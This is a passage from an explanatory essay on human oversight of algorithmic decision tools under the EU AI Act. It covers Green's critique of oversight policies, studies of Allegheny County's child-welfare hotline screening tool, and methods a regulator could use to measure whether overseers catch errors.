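Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act asks providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but many of its causes, such as workload, are under the deployer's control. It would also be hard to prove that a provider had failed to enable awareness. They ask whether the law should address the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it, and propose that the technical standards refer to the research on how people use AI. Most of those standards are unfinished,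 so this can still be done.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require oversight to be meaningful, for example by asking for training or explanations. He argued that all three approaches depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide reliably.

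Green thinks an oversight duty is worse than useless, because it makes a government more willing to adopt a flawed tool. An agency that wants to use an inaccurate score can answer critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Interviewed for the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complained that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

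A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court illustrates this reasoning. The court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the score's maker kept its method secret from both judges and defendants. The court justified this partly by judges' freedom to disregard the score, and it required written warnings about the score's limits.

Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the senior officials who chose the tool and the company that built it to the caseworker who didn't override it when it failed. Suppose the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a conscientious caseworker catches 30 of the mistakes. An inquiry into one of the other 20 will find the caseworker's name on the file, but not the name of whoever bought the tool and so made all 50 mistakes possible.

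This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to policies that rely on oversight alone. The Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 describes oversight as a protection especially against risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. Its fines fall on providers, deployers and other companies or public bodies in the supply chain. A regulator would therefore pursue a bank rather than its loan officer, although the Act does not stop the bank from blaming the officer.

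Experiments support Green's doubts about people's ability to oversee automated tools, but his claim that oversight duties lead governments to adopt worse tools is an inference from how officials and courts justify those tools. Testing this claim would require comparing what governments buy with and without such a duty. A duty could also have the opposite effect if the cost of training overseers deters an agency from buying a tool with marginal benefits.

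Under his alternative, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, rather than assume that it does. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process.

### The hotline workers in Allegheny County

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses county records on the family to predict, among other things, whether the child will be removed from home within two years. The tool shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. At the highest risk levels the default is to investigate, and workers need a supervisor's approval to override it.

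After the launch, a fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high and others were too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the displayed scores and the workers' decisions.

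If two families both get a score of 19, but one of them should have got 12, workers who simply follow the displayed score will investigate the two families equally often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers, who had not been told which scores were wrong, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

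The workers' decisions had changed after the tool arrived, which suggests that they were using the scores selectively rather than ignoring them. Their pattern of disagreement alone could not show this, because someone who ignores a score and judges each case well will also disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones.

The study has other limits. The recalculated score was free of the technical fault but was still only a prediction, so a decision that agreed with it wasn't necessarily right. The fault also produced errors that were relatively easy to catch, because a worker who can see a family's history may notice that a score doesn't fit it. A model that had learned a false pattern from the county's past decisions would produce scores that looked more plausible.

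*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) reports what Anna Kawakami and colleagues later learned by watching and interviewing workers at the hotline. The county had told the workers little about which facts went into the score, so they tried to work it out by guessing scores and comparing notes. They had information the model lacked, such as the caller's account and possible motives. They also knew that the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they were concerned with whether the child was safe now. Some felt pressure from the organisation to agree with the score.

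These workers knew little about the model, so the two studies together suggest that they caught mistakes because they knew about the families. This is a problem for a law that bases oversight on information about the system. Tapestry's allocators, by contrast, knew the rule well and used that knowledge to convince themselves to reject good recommendations. The two hotline studies are only loosely comparable, however, because the county had updated the tool by the time of the interviews. Workers might have done even better if they had known the tool's inputs.

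Another study of the hotline, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in 2022, found that workers reduced a racial disparity. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The main result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county. The smaller gap shows that the workers' overrides had a pattern, but not that their individual decisions were more accurate.

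The tool has remained controversial. In January 2023, when the county was still using it, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Workers can correct some of the tool's mistakes, but that doesn't settle whether the county should be scoring families.

Allegheny's workers had several advantages that deployers could provide elsewhere. They had a separate source of information, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they could override it. The Act requires that overseers have competence, training and authority, but no article expressly requires that they have information from outside the system or enough time for each case. A regulator could interpret the "necessary support" that deployers must give overseers to include both.

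### What a regulator could measure

The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement when they update the system. A regulator might also count overrides, but the total alone is weak evidence of whether oversight works. In this invented example, two agencies each handle 1,000 yes/no cases with a tool that is wrong in 100 of them.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
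|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 40 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 920 | 820 |

The tool alone would have been right 900 times. Agency A's overseers raise that number by 20, while Agency B's lower it by 80. Both agencies could show an inspector the same override rate and evidence that their staff had completed the same training.

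Updating a system based on raw overrides would help Agency A but damage Agency B. US immigration officials risked such damage when they adjusted their tool to reduce overrides.

To split overrides in this way, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong. Experts could review a random sample without seeing either the recommendation or the overseer's decision. The sample must include accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones, or the experts will not find the mistakes that the overseer missed. This works for a diagnosis that specialists can settle from a scan, but less well for a forecast of whether somebody will repay a loan.

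Another method is to plant mistakes. Airports already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then displays a message that the weapon was a test. A bank could occasionally give loan officers a recommendation it knows is wrong, then correct any wrong decision before it reaches the customer.

Testers can also use planted mistakes to estimate how many real ones overseers miss. Suppose overseers catch 60% of the planted mistakes, and expert review confirms that they also corrected 30 real ones. If real mistakes are equally easy to catch, there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50 of them, so overseers missed 20. If overseers catch only 40% of real mistakes, there were 75, and they missed 45. The estimate is therefore reliable only if planted mistakes are about as easy to catch as real ones. Testers should copy faults that have occurred in practice, including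 consistent biases, because odd-looking numbers are too easy to spot.

The frequency of planted mistakes also matters. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test that plants mistakes often will therefore make overseers look more vigilant than they usually are, while a test with few mistakes gives imprecise results. If overseers catch half of 100 planted mistakes, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, but with 10 mistakes it is about 31. A regulator could plant enough mistakes at a realistic rate to assess a department, but seldom enough to assess an individual.

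Even a good catch rate doesn't show that a person and the tool together decide better than either one alone. To test that, the deployer needs to have people decide some cases without the tool, then compare the person alone, the tool alone and the two together on the same kind of case. This comparison would show Agency B that it should retrain its overseers or restrict their overrides. The cases decided without the tool would also reveal any loss of skill.

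For forecasts, a regulator has to wait and audit the outcomes. The selective labels problem arises here too, but a bank can get round it by lending small amounts to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. A child-welfare agency can't leave children at risk for an experiment. An audit also can't rely on counting removals from home, because the agency partly decides those itself. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of Allegheny's tool, and colleagues therefore compared its scores with hospital records, and found that children with the highest scores had more visits for injuries.

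Audits of this kind need records of what the system recommended, what the overseer decided and what happened afterwards. The Act's logging duty covers only logs that a system generates automatically, which may not include the human decision. The six-month minimum for keeping these logs is also short, since many borrowers who default do so years after the loan.
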